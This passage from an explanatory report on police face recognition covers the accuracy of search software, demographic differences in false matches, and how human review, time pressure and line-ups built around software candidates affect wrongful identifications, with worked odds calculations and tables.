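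A high threshold misses far fewer true matches when the photographs are good. On passport-style images, the programs that Edakoth and colleagues tested missed no more than 1 per cent of true matches, even at a false match rate of one in a million. Most of the offenders whom a high threshold misses will be people whose photographs are poor.

### What NIST's tests have found

Vendors send their software to NIST, which runs it on image collections that the vendors cannot see. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in the latest one-to-many test, in which the software searches a gallery. The company was describing its own product, but the leading programs do perform very well. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15 per cent for software from the Japanese company NEC.

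NIST compares such miss rates at a strict threshold, where only three in 1,000 searches for people outside the gallery return a false candidate, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST*. If a police search achieved both rates and the culprit was in the gallery half the time, more than 99 per cent of the names returned would be right. If the culprit was there one time in ten, 97 per cent would still be right. A force with good photographs, current software and a strict threshold should therefore do far better than the 71 per cent in the worked example.

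Face matching becomes less accurate as the pictures get worse. NEC's *NIST Validation* quotes a 2022 NIST test in which one of the company's programs missed 0.17 per cent of people on mugshots and 1.2 per cent on webcam pictures, at the same false positive rate. Paravision's *NIST FRVT 1:N Face Recognition Performance Assessment*, an older white paper by another vendor, reports a miss rate of 39 per cent for faces in full profile at a strict threshold, even though the company's software ranked first in several profile categories.

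Programs have improved since then. Grother placed a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people, then used ten programs to search it with other pictures of himself. A picture with his head turned 90 degrees returned the portrait in first place with a high score, as did one with his head tipped by 55 degrees. Of the three hardest pictures, one produced only a weak match, another returned the portrait at rank 15 with just one program, and the last did not return it in the top 50. This demonstration used only one man's face, so it gives no error rate, but it suggests that old figures for difficult poses are out of date. Newer figures don't apply to police who still run old software.

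### Differences by sex, age and ethnic group

False matches are more common for some groups than for others. NIST updated its one-to-many results by sex and region of birth in December 2025, using region of birth as a stand-in for ethnic group. It searched a gallery of about 728,000 border-crossing photographs using high-quality, visa-style pictures. For each program, it set the threshold so that 0.2 per cent of searches for East European women who were not in the gallery returned a false candidate, then measured the rate for other groups at the same threshold.

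In one result that NIST highlights, about 40 per cent of searches for East Asian women returned a false candidate, about 200 times the rate for East European women. Part of the gap arose because the gallery held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but the rate per comparison was still about 60 times as high. NIST also highlights a rate for West African women about 19 times that for East European women, and another result in which no group's rate was more than three times that for East European women. The choice of program therefore matters a great deal, but even a threefold difference can do harm. If it tripled the expected number of false candidates in the worked example, the share of right names would fall from 71 to 54 per cent.

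Age also affects the rate of false matches. In NIST's separate tests of one-to-one comparison, one program, using the same threshold throughout, falsely matched different Polish men aged 20 to 35 in about one in 16,000 comparisons and different Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72. Across programs, NIST finds more false matches among women, among Asian and African faces, and among the old and the very young, though there are exceptions.

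A group can be a minority in the gallery and still account for most of the errors. NIST gives an invented example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, in which the software confuses two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million. If police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, about 200 of the searches for women return a false candidate, compared with only eight of the searches for men.

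Better cameras would not remove these differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces, which shows up even in pristine pictures, and adds that gaps between groups can arise when a program was trained on images of too few people from some groups. Missed matches depend more on photography. For example, a program is more likely to miss a person whose dark skin is underexposed. A search using dim video of a Black suspect may therefore be more likely both to miss him if he is in the gallery and to match him to an innocent Black man.

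### How crime footage differs from the test images

Visa applicants face the camera in good light and can be asked to sit again, but a robber does not cooperate. Grother calls the range of conditions within which face recognition can be expected to work the "capture envelope". It covers head position, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression, and whether something hides the face. Hats, masks and cheap cameras regularly put a suspect's image outside this range, as in Christopher Gatlin's case.

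Grother shows that a bad picture can produce a false match instead of no match. When a face measures only 32 by 24 pixels, a program may give two different people a high score, because the image is unlike any it should have to process. Both missed matches and false matches increase as a head turns away from the camera. A threshold that lets through one false match in 100 million on mugshots may therefore let through many more on frames from a doorbell camera, and the police would see nothing unusual in the score.

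NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) included webcam pictures, profile views and "wild" images as well as frontal mugshots, so critics who say that NIST tests on pictures that are too good are only partly right. NIST concedes that it does not hold pictures with every kind of defect, but says its good pictures are enough to show the differences between groups. It adds that poor pictures might widen or narrow those differences, depending on the program, and that researchers have not yet established which. Vendors also submit prototypes, so the program with the published score may not be the one that a police force has installed.

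### Decisions to take before a search

A force should decide four things before anyone uploads a picture, because an investigator with a serious case and only one poor image will be tempted to use it anyway.

The first is the minimum quality of the probe image. A rule might set a minimum face size in pixels and a maximum head angle, exclude faces covered by a mask or hood, and require the original file instead of a photograph of a screen. The right cut-offs vary between programs, so a force could find its own by filming volunteers with ordinary shop and street cameras, searching for them in a gallery that contains only some of them, and noting the image quality at which errors start to rise.

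A force should set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate, as NIST advises, because a system normally applies one threshold to everybody and cannot adjust it for each face. NIST also advises running large batches of trial searches on the installed system to measure that rate. The force can then put its own numbers into the table above and decide how many innocent people it will accept as candidates for each extra offender it finds.

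Police also have to limit the length of the candidate list. Argueta and colleagues describe an experiment in which government face examiners in Australia worked through lists of 10, 50 and 100 images. With longer lists, the examiners picked more wrong people and found fewer right ones. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) explains that a true match can appear anywhere on the list, which gives police a reason to ask for a long one. In Robert Williams's case, the examiner chose the ninth image on a list of 243.

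Finally, the search must be able to return nobody. NIST accepts a fixed-length list with no threshold for investigations in which people review the results, but notes that the false positive rate per search is then 100 per cent. If the culprit is missing from the gallery half the time, the top name will be wrong in at least half of all searches, however good the software is, and only the reviewer can correct that. With a threshold of one in 100 million, 369 of the 1,000 searches in the example return nobody, and in 335 of those the culprit was not in the gallery.

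## Comparing the images: who reviews, how, and under what time pressure

After a search returns candidates, a reviewer compares each photograph with the probe image and can reject them all. The reviewer usually does not know the people in the photographs, which makes the comparison difficult. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, put the average person's error rate in standard tests at 20 to 30 per cent, even under favourable conditions. Fysh and Bindemann (2017), in *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, suggest that people underestimate the difficulty because they are much better at recognising faces they already know.

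### The review step by step

Trained examiners compare faces feature by feature, a method called morphological analysis, instead of judging the overall likeness. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), which writes guidance for practitioners, has published a list of features to compare, and ASTM (2018), a standards organisation, refers to it in its own standard list. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), a proposed standard written by a committee of US forensic specialists, describes the whole method. The guide does not cover face recognition software, so precautions against being influenced by the software have to come from experiments on reviewers.

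The reviewer should start with the probe image alone and decide whether it is good enough to compare, noting which features are visible and which are hidden by blur, shadow, the angle of the head or clothing. These notes are best written before the reviewer looks at any candidate, because a smudge on a cheek can start to look like a mole once the reviewer has seen a candidate with a mole there. If too little of the face is visible, the review ends and the result is inconclusive.

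The reviewer then compares the faces at three levels of detail, from coarsest to finest: components such as the nose, mouth and ears; the parts of each component, such as the nostrils or ear lobe; and the shape, position and symmetry of those parts. The reviewer also compares scars, marks and tattoos. OSAC warns against labels such as "round face" or "Roman nose" because different reviewers apply them differently. It allows reviewers to lay one image over the other only as an aid, and only when both show the face from the same viewpoint. It rules out identifying people by measuring distances and angles in photographs, a method that has given inconsistent results.

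The reviewer should write down differences before similarities. A list of similarities mostly repeats what the search has already found, as the examiner's list did in Robert Williams's case. A difference is more informative if the reviewer asks what could explain it. Age, weight, lighting or a cheap lens can change how a face looks. But if a sharp probe image shows clear skin where the candidate already had a scar at the time of the offence, the reviewer should reject the candidate.

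Reviewers should have three possible answers: the images appear to show the same person, they appear to show different people, or the comparison is inconclusive. They should be free to answer "inconclusive" often, because a blurred frame may not support any other answer, and a reviewer who has to choose between yes and no will report some uncertain comparisons as matches. An inconclusive result, like a rejection, should keep the name from going forward as a match.

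Throughout the comparison, the reviewer should not know the similarity score, the candidate's rank on the list, the candidate's name and criminal record, or what the investigator thinks of the case. A colleague or the software has to remove these details and shuffle the candidates, because telling reviewers to ignore the details may not work. Hua and colleagues describe an experiment in which a fictitious algorithm labelled 60 per cent of face pairs correctly and 20 per cent wrongly, and left the rest unresolved. People did better on the correctly labelled pairs and worse on the wrongly labelled ones, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels.

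A second reviewer should then repeat the comparison without knowing the first answer. OSAC calls this verification and says that it should happen when an examiner prepares evidence for court, may happen when a reviewer checks an investigative lead, and rarely happens in quick comparisons at a checkpoint. The guide lets each agency decide based on its procedures, time and resources. A comparison that leads to an arrest will often be a check of an investigative lead, for which the second review is optional.

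Comparing features probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. Edakoth and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced reviewers became more accurate when told to focus on particular features. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) note that nobody had validated the training guidelines for face comparison at the time, and that some recommended methods had failed to improve accuracy.

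### How many false matches reviewers catch

Edakoth and colleagues tested whether people notice when face recognition software is wrong. They ran four commercial algorithms on passport-style photographs of about 2,000 people and selected pairs of different people that each algorithm had rated as very similar. They showed the pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in face comparison. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one algorithm, nine showing different people and three showing the same person, on a seven-point scale from certain they were different people to certain they were the same person.

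The false pairs came from three security settings. At the loosest, where the software confuses between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches. At the strictest, where it confuses between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they accepted 21 per cent. They accepted only 67 per cent of the true matches. "Not sure" counted as a rejection.

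When a system uses a higher match threshold, its false matches are harder for reviewers to catch. A low threshold lets through many pairs of people who have something in common but are easy for a person to tell apart. Raising the threshold removes those pairs and leaves false matches between people who look very much alike.

A more accurate algorithm can have a similar effect on a candidate list. Argueta and colleagues describe research by Clothier and others comparing lists from older and newer programs. The newer programs found closer lookalikes, so examiners were less likely to pick the right person when he was on the list and less likely to reject everyone when he wasn't.

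A strict threshold still leaves far fewer innocent people wrongly matched after review. Between the loosest and strictest settings in the study, the software's false matches fall about a hundredfold, while the share of them that reviewers accept rises only two and a half times. But a force can't assume that reviewers who caught nine out of ten errors on its old system will catch the same share on a new one.

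At the strictest setting, volunteers also accepted nearly twice as many false matches from some algorithms as from others, although all four algorithms were about equally accurate on their own. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that agencies consider this when they buy software. That is sensible, but the comparison rests on only three false pairs from each algorithm at that setting. The study had 801 reviewers but only 39 pairs of faces, of which nine were false matches at the strictest setting and six were true matches. The figures of 21 and 67 per cent are therefore fairly precise estimates of how people judged these faces, but other faces could give quite different results.

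### From 71 to 89 per cent

In the worked example, police ran 1,000 searches and received 450 correct names and 181 wrong ones, so 71 per cent of the names were correct. If reviewers accept 67 per cent of the correct names and 21 per cent of the wrong ones, they pass 302 correct names and 38 wrong ones to investigators, so about 89 per cent of the names investigators receive are correct.

The calculation is easier to reuse in terms of odds. Review multiplies the odds that a name is right by the share of true matches that reviewers accept, divided by the share of false matches that they accept:

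odds after review = odds before review × (true matches accepted ÷ false matches accepted)

Here the odds before review are 450 to 181, or about 2.5 to 1. Multiplying them by 67/21, or about 3.2, gives odds after review of about 8 to 1. If reviewers accepted true and false matches equally often, the odds would stay the same, however many names they rejected.

Reviewers spare 143 innocent people from further investigation but also reject 148 offenders, a third of those the software had found. In the same example, a stricter threshold with a false match rate of one in a billion found 400 offenders and returned 24 innocent people, which is better than the reviewed results on both counts. That comparison assumes photographs good enough for the software to keep finding most offenders at a strict threshold. With poor crime footage, it might return almost nobody. Still, a force should not set a loose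 threshold and rely on untrained reviewers to correct the results. They are more useful for spotting details an algorithm may ignore, such as a tattoo, or for recognizing that the probe image is too poor to use.

The real gain could easily be smaller than 18 percentage points. The example uses a false match rate of one in 100 million, which is much stricter than anything Edakoth and colleagues tested, and its gallery holds 40 million images instead of a couple of thousand. Both differences make the remaining false matches look more like the person being searched for. The volunteers also worked with evenly lit, front-facing photographs, had no time limit and did not see an answer from the algorithm that could sway them. Because three-quarters of their pairs showed different people, they may have become more inclined to answer "different" than a police reviewer would be.

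The volunteers may also have looked worse than a good police reviewer because they had no training and the researchers chose hard pairs. These were the false matches with the highest scores in each band and the true matches with the lowest scores above the strictest threshold. The last two rows of the table use invented acceptance rates to show how much the result depends on the reviewer.

| What reviewers accept | Right names passed on | Wrong names passed on | Share of names that are right |
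|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, which is the same as no review | 450 | 181 | 71% |
| 67% of right names and 21% of wrong ones, as in the study | 302 | 38 | 89% |
| 67% of right names and 40% of wrong ones | 302 | 72 | 81% |
| 90% of right names and 70% of wrong ones | 405 | 127 | 76% |

The reviewer in the last row mostly agrees with the software. This reviewer keeps far more of the offenders, which may please investigators, but does little to protect innocent people.

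### What happens when reviewers see the software's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence, or without looking for other evidence. To measure it, Hua and colleagues asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces online. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system and could change theirs. The researchers set the system to be right 92.3 per cent of the time and told all the participants this.

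Seeing the system's answers raised participants' average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent. They would have scored 92.3 per cent by copying every answer, so they must have overruled the system many times when it was right. They were also not a reliable safeguard when it was wrong. On the pairs it got wrong, people were less accurate after seeing its answer than before, because some of them gave up their own correct answer.

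People were most likely to adopt the system's answer when they were unsure of their own. When the system was wrong, participants who had been guessing switched to its answer 33 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who had been certain. This is a problem for police work because a poor image makes the reviewer less certain and the software more likely to be wrong. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's decision influenced people more when masks covered part of the faces.

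In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, the faces had disappeared from the screen by the time participants saw the system's answer. Police reviewers can look at the images again, which might help them resist a wrong answer. It would still be safer for reviewers to write down their own answer before the score appears, so that nobody can mistake the software's result for the reviewer's judgment.

### Haste, fatigue and long candidate lists

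Fysh and Bindemann tested the effect of time pressure on 80 students, who each compared 200 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair came from a student card, and the other was a portrait taken at least three months later. Only 15 of the pairs showed different people. An on-screen dial showed the students whether they were keeping up with a target, which varied between ten and two seconds a pair.

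Accuracy fell slightly when the target was four seconds or less. The students made about 7 per cent more errors at four seconds than at ten. In a second experiment, 60 other students made about 5 per cent more errors at four seconds than at six, and the shorter targets made them more likely to say that two faces belonged to the same person.

Time spent on the task did more harm. In the first experiment, the students recognised 74 per cent of the mismatched pairs in the first block of 40 but only 53 per cent in the last, while their accuracy on true matches rose from 66 to 81 per cent. Their overall ability to tell faces apart had hardly changed, but they had become more likely to answer "same person". That shift is dangerous in police reviews because each wrong "same person" answer may send an investigator after somebody innocent.

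The figures for mismatches are rough, since each student saw only three in a block, and the smaller fall in the second experiment, from 63 to 54 per cent, was not statistically significant. However, Bindemann, Fysh and colleagues had already found the same drift in *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), using better photographs and mismatches in half of the pairs. The drift appeared whether the time targets became tighter or looser during the session, so haste alone cannot explain it. Rest breaks may not prevent it either, since Fysh and Bindemann cite earlier work in which people became worse at spotting impostors over a long session despite regular breaks.

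Reviewers also tend to miss things that are rare. White and colleagues cite laboratory work in which people checking photo identity cards missed more impostors when only 10 per cent of the cards were false. Very accurate software could make its few errors harder to catch, both because the people it confuses look so alike and because reviewers have stopped expecting mistakes. White and colleagues suggest measuring how often staff make errors by adding candidates with known answers to their normal workload. A police force could do this with known false matches, which would also show how long reviewers can work before they start accepting them.

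Reviewers do worse when the candidate list is long. In their Australian experiments on list length, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018, *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*) found this effect in both inexperienced and experienced reviewers. With lists of 100 images, both groups also took longer and were less confident, so the extra time did not make up for the extra faces.

Heyer and colleagues also found that faster judgments were more accurate. Their analysis of response times suggests that this was because the quick answers came from easier cases, so the finding is not a reason for managers to hurry reviewers. Reviewers who recognised the right person usually did so quickly. When they failed to find anybody, they went on to guess, often wrongly.

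Suppose a reviewer correctly settles eight clear cases in five seconds each, then spends a minute on each of two blurred ones and gets one wrong. Her fast answers are 100 per cent accurate and her slow answers 50 per cent, because the blurred images are harder to judge. A five-second limit would give her less time to study those images and might keep her from concluding that she could not tell.

To measure the effect of time pressure, researchers have to set the time themselves instead of letting people choose it. Fysh and Bindemann did this and found that accuracy fell when people had less time. Hua and colleagues, who showed each pair for two, five or ten seconds, found the same for people working without the software's help. Their participants also relied on the software more when rushed, changing their answer on 17.7 per cent of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8 per cent after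 a ten-second look. On pairs that the software got wrong, seeing its answer cut accuracy by 44 per cent after two seconds and by 31 per cent after ten. This difference was not statistically significant, but with only two software errors at each speed, the experiment was unlikely to detect a real one. An earlier version with an easier set of faces showed the same pattern, also without statistical significance.

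Allowing more time won't help if reviewers don't use it. Fysh and Bindemann's students took only about three seconds per pair when they had eight. Requiring reviewers to write notes on each feature would at least slow them down. These experiments measured snap judgments by students and members of the public, so they don't show how many minutes a police reviewer needs for a full comparison.

### Novices, trained examiners and super-recognisers

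Comparing faces at work for years does not seem to make people good at it. White and colleagues tested 24 Australian passport officers who checked candidate lists as part of their daily work, seven specialist examiners and 48 untrained people. Everybody had 18 seconds to decide whether an applicant appeared among eight photographs that software had picked from a passport database, and if so, which one. The untrained people were right on 47.6 per cent of the lists, the passport officers on 48.1 per cent and the examiners on 69.1 per cent.

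The passport officers had worked there for eight years on average, but length of service did not predict their scores. Individual passport staff, including the examiners, scored from 20 to 85 per cent. The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong person less often, which is the skill police most need in a reviewer. They missed the right person about as often as everyone else. The group of examiners was very small, and they still got three lists in ten wrong, although they had far less time than a proper examination takes.

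Some people, known as super-recognisers, are exceptionally good at recognising faces without any training. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports tests of seven of them. On difficult pairs, super-recognisers scored 97 per cent, forensic examiners 90 per cent and students 82 per cent. On candidate lists like those in the passport office, the scores were 76, 69 and 46 per cent, respectively. Both expert groups were clearly better than the students on the lists, but with so few people tested, the gap between super-recognisers and examiners may be due to chance.

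OSAC acknowledges that super-recognisers are as accurate as trained examiners, but it does not accept a judgement of the whole face as a method. Because a super-recogniser's impression is not a documented comparison, a force that employs super-recognisers should have them record the features too, so that somebody else can check the reasoning.

Experience in another forensic field does not substitute for training in face comparison. In a test on extremely hard pairs, trained face examiners, as a group, outperformed everyone else, including 53 fingerprint examiners (UNSW, 2018). *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage for Masked Face* (Noyes, 2025) reports that 61 face examiners and 39 professional teams also outperformed the comparison group on 20 pairs in which a mask hid part of the face.

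It is less clear how to produce a good examiner. White and colleagues could not tell whether their seven specialists had natural talent, had learned from feedback and from working together, or had stayed in the job because they were good at it. The review *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* concludes that experience, specialist training and expert status are poor guides to how well a particular person will do. People also have little insight into their own ability, so a force cannot rely on asking for volunteers who think they are good with faces.

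Agencies should test candidates for the reviewing job and keep testing those they hire. White and colleagues argue that selecting staff this way would improve accuracy at little cost. The test should include false matches from the software the force uses, since some programs' errors may be harder to spot than others'. It should include both passport photographs and frames from street and shop cameras. Agencies should count wrong acceptances separately from missed matches, because a reviewer who answers "different" every time would never accuse an innocent person but would miss every true match.

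By these standards, many of the people who approve matches are novices. In Kimberlee Williams's case, for example, the Maryland detectives did the face comparison themselves, already knowing that someone else had named her.

### When two reviewers are only one check

Rules that require two people to approve a match assume that the second can catch the first one's mistakes. In the worked example, a single reviewer passes on 302 right names and 38 wrong ones. If a second reviewer had the same ability and made mistakes independently of the first, and a name went forward only when both accepted it, they would pass on 202 right names and only eight wrong ones. Of the names passed on, 96 per cent would then be right.

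If the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the result is still 302 right names and 38 wrong ones, and the chance that the name is right remains 89 per cent. An investigator or judge who sees two signatures in the file may still believe that the match is much more reliable.

People lean towards an answer they have already seen, even when it comes from a person. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision, which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human, and others saw none. The earlier decision influenced the volunteers' judgments, regardless of which source they thought it came from. Telling a second reviewer that a colleague has confirmed the match could therefore do as much harm as showing them the software's answer.

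If a force sends only accepted matches for a second review, the second reviewer knows the first reviewer's answer in every case. To hide that answer, the force should mix in matches that the first reviewer rejected, along with some known false ones. The second reviewer also needs the original images rather than a copy with the matching features circled, and neither reviewer should know the investigator's theory of the case.

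Even then, their mistakes will not be completely independent, because both see the same two pictures, and a likeness that fools one person is more likely than average to fool another. The 96 per cent is therefore the best case. Running a second algorithm has the same weakness. Of the nine false matches at the strictest setting in the study by Edakoth and colleagues, three came from two of the four algorithms.

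Requiring both reviewers to accept a match also loses more than half of the offenders the software found. A third reviewer could decide the cases on which the first two disagree. If all three worked independently and were as accurate as the volunteers, a majority vote would accept about 335 right names and 21 wrong ones, which is more right names and fewer wrong ones than a single reviewer would accept. The third reviewer should not know that the first two disagreed.

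Reviewers can still discuss a case, provided that each has recorded an answer first, because the gains from combining opinions come from separate judgments. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) reports that groups performed more predictably than individuals, and that combining one examiner's decisions with those of the best algorithm gave perfect accuracy on that test. Police could not expect the same from adding a reviewer's rating to the score that produced the candidate. In the test, researchers had chosen the pairs, and the examiner and the algorithm each judged them independently. In a police search, the reviewer sees a candidate because the algorithm scored that candidate highly, so adding the score again would count the same evidence twice.

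## Finding evidence that does not depend on the match

Even after two careful reviewers have accepted a match, it still rests on a likeness between two pictures. Before making an arrest, police need independent evidence, which links the person to the offence and would exist even if the software had never named that person. An investigator can check for it with a removal test, which involves taking the software's answer and everything that exists only because of it out of the file, then seeing what still links the person to the offence.

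Suppose the file on a stolen watch contains a face match, a detective's note that the two photographs look alike, a witness's choice from a photo line-up, and a record of the matched man selling the watch online two days after the theft. A reviewer who sets aside the match must also set aside the note and the line-up, because without the match nobody would have compared this man's photograph with the thief's or shown it to the witness. The sale is then the only evidence in the file linking him to the theft. Police may have looked at his account only because of the match, but he would have sold the watch whatever the software returned.

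### Which checks can exclude a person, and how long they take

The table puts common checks roughly in order of time and cost. The times are estimates and vary between police forces.

| Check | Rough time | Result that counts against the match | Does a result that fits the candidate pass the removal test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height, build and age | Minutes | A difference that clothing or the camera angle cannot explain | Yes, but it is weak because many people fit |
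| Scars and tattoos | Minutes | Bare skin in the video where the candidate had a tattoo | Yes, and it is strong if the mark is unusual |
| Home address | Minutes | A home hundreds of miles away and no sign of travel | Yes, but living nearby links nobody to an offence |
| Custody records | Minutes | The candidate was in a cell at the time | No, since nearly everyone was free that day |
| An officer's own look at the photographs | Minutes | A clear difference between the faces | No |
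| Plate-reader records | Minutes to hours | The candidate was driving somewhere else | Yes, if the car was near the scene |
| Phone call or voluntary interview | An hour to a few days | An alibi that somebody else can confirm | Yes, if the candidate knows something only the offender would know |
| Photo line-up built around the candidate | Hours to days | The witness picks a filler or nobody | No |
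| Work records | Hours to days | The candidate was at work | No, since a day off links nobody to an offence |
| Shop and bank records | Days | The order or payment leads to somebody else | Yes, if it leads to the candidate |
| Phone location | Days to weeks, often with a court order | The phone was elsewhere | Yes, if the phone was at the scene |
| Fingerprints and DNA | Days to months | The offender's traces belong to somebody else | Yes, and it is often the strongest link |

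Most of the quick checks are much better at ruling a person out than at confirming a match. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 per cent of right candidates and 40 per cent of wrong ones fit a witness's estimate of the thief's height. A fit then multiplies the odds that the name is right by 95/40, or about 2.4, while a clear misfit divides them by 60/5, or 12. An investigator who finds that the height fits, the candidate lives in town and no tattoo contradicts the video has found no reason to drop the candidate, but has almost no evidence to justify an arrest.

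A suspect's distance from the scene seldom rules them out by itself, since people do travel to commit fraud. But when the distance is large, the investigator should look for a flight, a hotel bill or a card payment near the scene before going further.

Evidence can also pass the removal test and still prove only that the candidate was there. Jason Vernau's phone would have been at the Miami bank on the right day, because he was cashing his own cheque. Phone and car records also locate only the phone or car, which somebody else may have been carrying or driving.

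Police can make the slowest checks much faster by asking the candidate for evidence. An innocent person will often hand over time cards, bank statements or a phone's location history the same day, while a court order might take weeks. Perry Tarrant, a former assistant police chief hired as an expert by Robert Williams's lawyers in his lawsuit, argues in *Police Practices and Training Expert Report of Perry Tarrant* (2023) that a detective with reasonable suspicion should have invited Williams to an interview without arresting him. Williams could then have given his alibi. The ACLU's complaint says he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

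Detectives can fairly object that a guilty person who gets a phone call may run, threaten a witness or throw away the stolen goods. With a violent suspect, police should first do the checks that won't alert the suspect, and perhaps never make the call. But in Williams's case, the watches had been missing for seven months when the detective took over, and another eight months passed before the arrest, so there was time for every check in the table.

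Police should also ask whoever ran the search how good the probe image was and what the other results showed, which can be done in one email. Tarrant reports that the detective never asked either question. The state police had rated the image "poor", and Williams's expired driver's licence had come up in only one of the three sets of results that the examiners viewed. Both facts made the lead weaker than it looked, though neither would have cleared him.

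If a quick check contradicts the match, the investigator should resolve the contradiction before applying for a warrant and record how they did so. The investigator in Robert Dillon's case instead left the phone call and the plate search out of the application.

### Why a line-up built around a candidate is not independent

A line-up can fail the removal test even though the witness saw the culprit and knows nothing about the software. The software picked the suspect's photograph, perhaps out of millions, because it resembled the culprit. An officer then typically picks five fillers because they resemble the suspect or fit a general description. The suspect therefore looks more like the culprit than the fillers do.

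Kovera (2023), a psychologist who was an expert for Williams, writes in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues* that witnesses tend to choose the photograph that best fits their memory, if the fit is good enough. If the culprit is not in the line-up, the best fit will probably be the innocent person whom the software selected.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Witnesses Confuse Innocent and Guilty Suspects with ‘Unfair’ Lineups* describes a related experiment. Some participants saw a photo line-up in which only the suspect had the culprit's distinguishing feature, while others saw line-ups that the researchers had altered so that the suspect did not stand out. People who saw the unfair version were more willing to pick the suspect and less able to tell a guilty suspect from an innocent one.

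In 2023, after Porcha Woodruff's arrest became public, Detroit's police chief conceded that going straight from a search to a line-up can "taint the photo lineup", because the person in it may merely look most like the suspect. The ACLU quotes him in its brief in her case.

Adding witnesses helps less than it seems to. Kovera reports that in 32 per cent of the mistaken-identification cases in the Innocence Project's database of DNA exonerations, several witnesses picked the same innocent person. Jalil Richardson says two witnesses misidentified him in his case.

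### The Notre Dame experiment

Argueta and colleagues tested the problem directly in a July 2026 preprint. They had 104 students at the University of Notre Dame judge 622 line-ups in all. The photographs were police mugshots of African-American men, eight of whom stood in for the culprit.

Each student first learned a target's face by holding one photograph of him and sorting eight others into two piles, four of the target and four of other men. The student could not go on until the piles were right, which usually took one to five minutes. After a one-minute break, the student saw six photographs one at a time and answered yes or no to each. The instructions came from a form that police in Portland, Oregon, use.

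Some line-ups contained a different photograph of the target. In the rest, the researchers replaced him with an innocent look-alike, the man whom face recognition software ranked closest to the target in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. All line-ups for a given target used the same five fillers.

| Who was in the suspect's place | Students who picked him | Students who picked a filler | Students who picked nobody |
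|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 54.9% | 14.7% | 30.4% |
| Look-alike from 500 images | 8.2% | 32.2% | 59.6% |
| Look-alike from 5,000 images | 8.7% | 34.1% | 57.2% |
| Look-alike from 24,000 images | 20.2% | 42.3% | 37.5% |

With the smallest gallery, students picked the look-alike only slightly more often than the average filler, in 8.2 per cent of line-ups compared with 6.4 per cent. With the largest gallery, they picked him more than twice as often as the average filler, in 20.2 per cent of line-ups compared with 8.5 per cent. The software's measurements fit this explanation. Between the smallest and largest galleries, the look-alikes' average similarity to the target rose from 0.18 to 0.41, on a scale where 1 means identical templates, while their similarity to the fillers barely changed.

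Argueta and colleagues also conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes, but the evidence is weaker. On a scale of one to ten, students who picked somebody from a line-up without the target rated their confidence at an average of 5.8 with the smallest gallery, 5.4 with the middle one and 6.2 with the largest. The largest gallery differed significantly from the middle one but not from the smallest, and the averages include students who picked a filler. Students who picked somebody when the target was present were more confident, averaging 7.5.

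### What a witness's pick is worth

A pick can be weighed in the same way as a reviewer's decision:

odds after the pick = odds before the pick × (share who pick a guilty suspect ÷ share who pick an innocent one)

This multiplier is 54.9/8.2, or about 6.7, with the smallest gallery and 54.9/20.2, or about 2.7, with the largest. The multiplier for the same choice by the same kind of witness is therefore less than half as large when the suspect came from the largest gallery.

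In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, a witness's pick with a multiplier of 2.7 raises the chance that the match is right from 71 to 87 per cent. In the version where the culprit was in the gallery only one time in ten, the software returned 90 right names and 300 wrong ones. If police took all of them straight to line-ups, witnesses would pick 49 offenders and 61 innocent people. A person identified by both the software and a witness would therefore still be more likely to be the wrong person than the right one.

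How far away a candidate lived affects the chance that they are the right person more than a witness's pick does. In the earlier example, a candidate who lived 300 miles away had a 9 per cent chance of being the right person, and a witness picking the candidate raises this only to 21 per cent.

A witness's failure to pick the suspect is also evidence. With the largest gallery, it multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by about 0.57, or by about 0.35 if the witness picks a filler. An investigator who counts a pick as confirmation but blames a failure to pick on bad memory will overestimate the strength of the case against any suspect.

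These multipliers are rough. The 20.2 per cent comes from 21 picks in 104 line-ups, and by chance alone the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.1. The real uncertainty is wider, because the experiment had only eight targets and each student judged six line-ups. Different students saw the line-ups with the target and those with a look-alike from the largest gallery, and two of the six targets differed between the two sets. Some of the difference in results might therefore come from the faces or the students.

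It is harder to tell how the figures apply to police work. The galleries were far smaller than the roughly 49 million photographs in the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest, and a larger gallery should produce closer look-alikes. The fillers were also better than many that police use. They were the 21st to 25th closest men to the target in the 5,000-image gallery, whereas a Detroit detective in Williams's case took fillers from a stock of saved photographs. Both differences suggest a pick in a real case may be worth less than 2.7.

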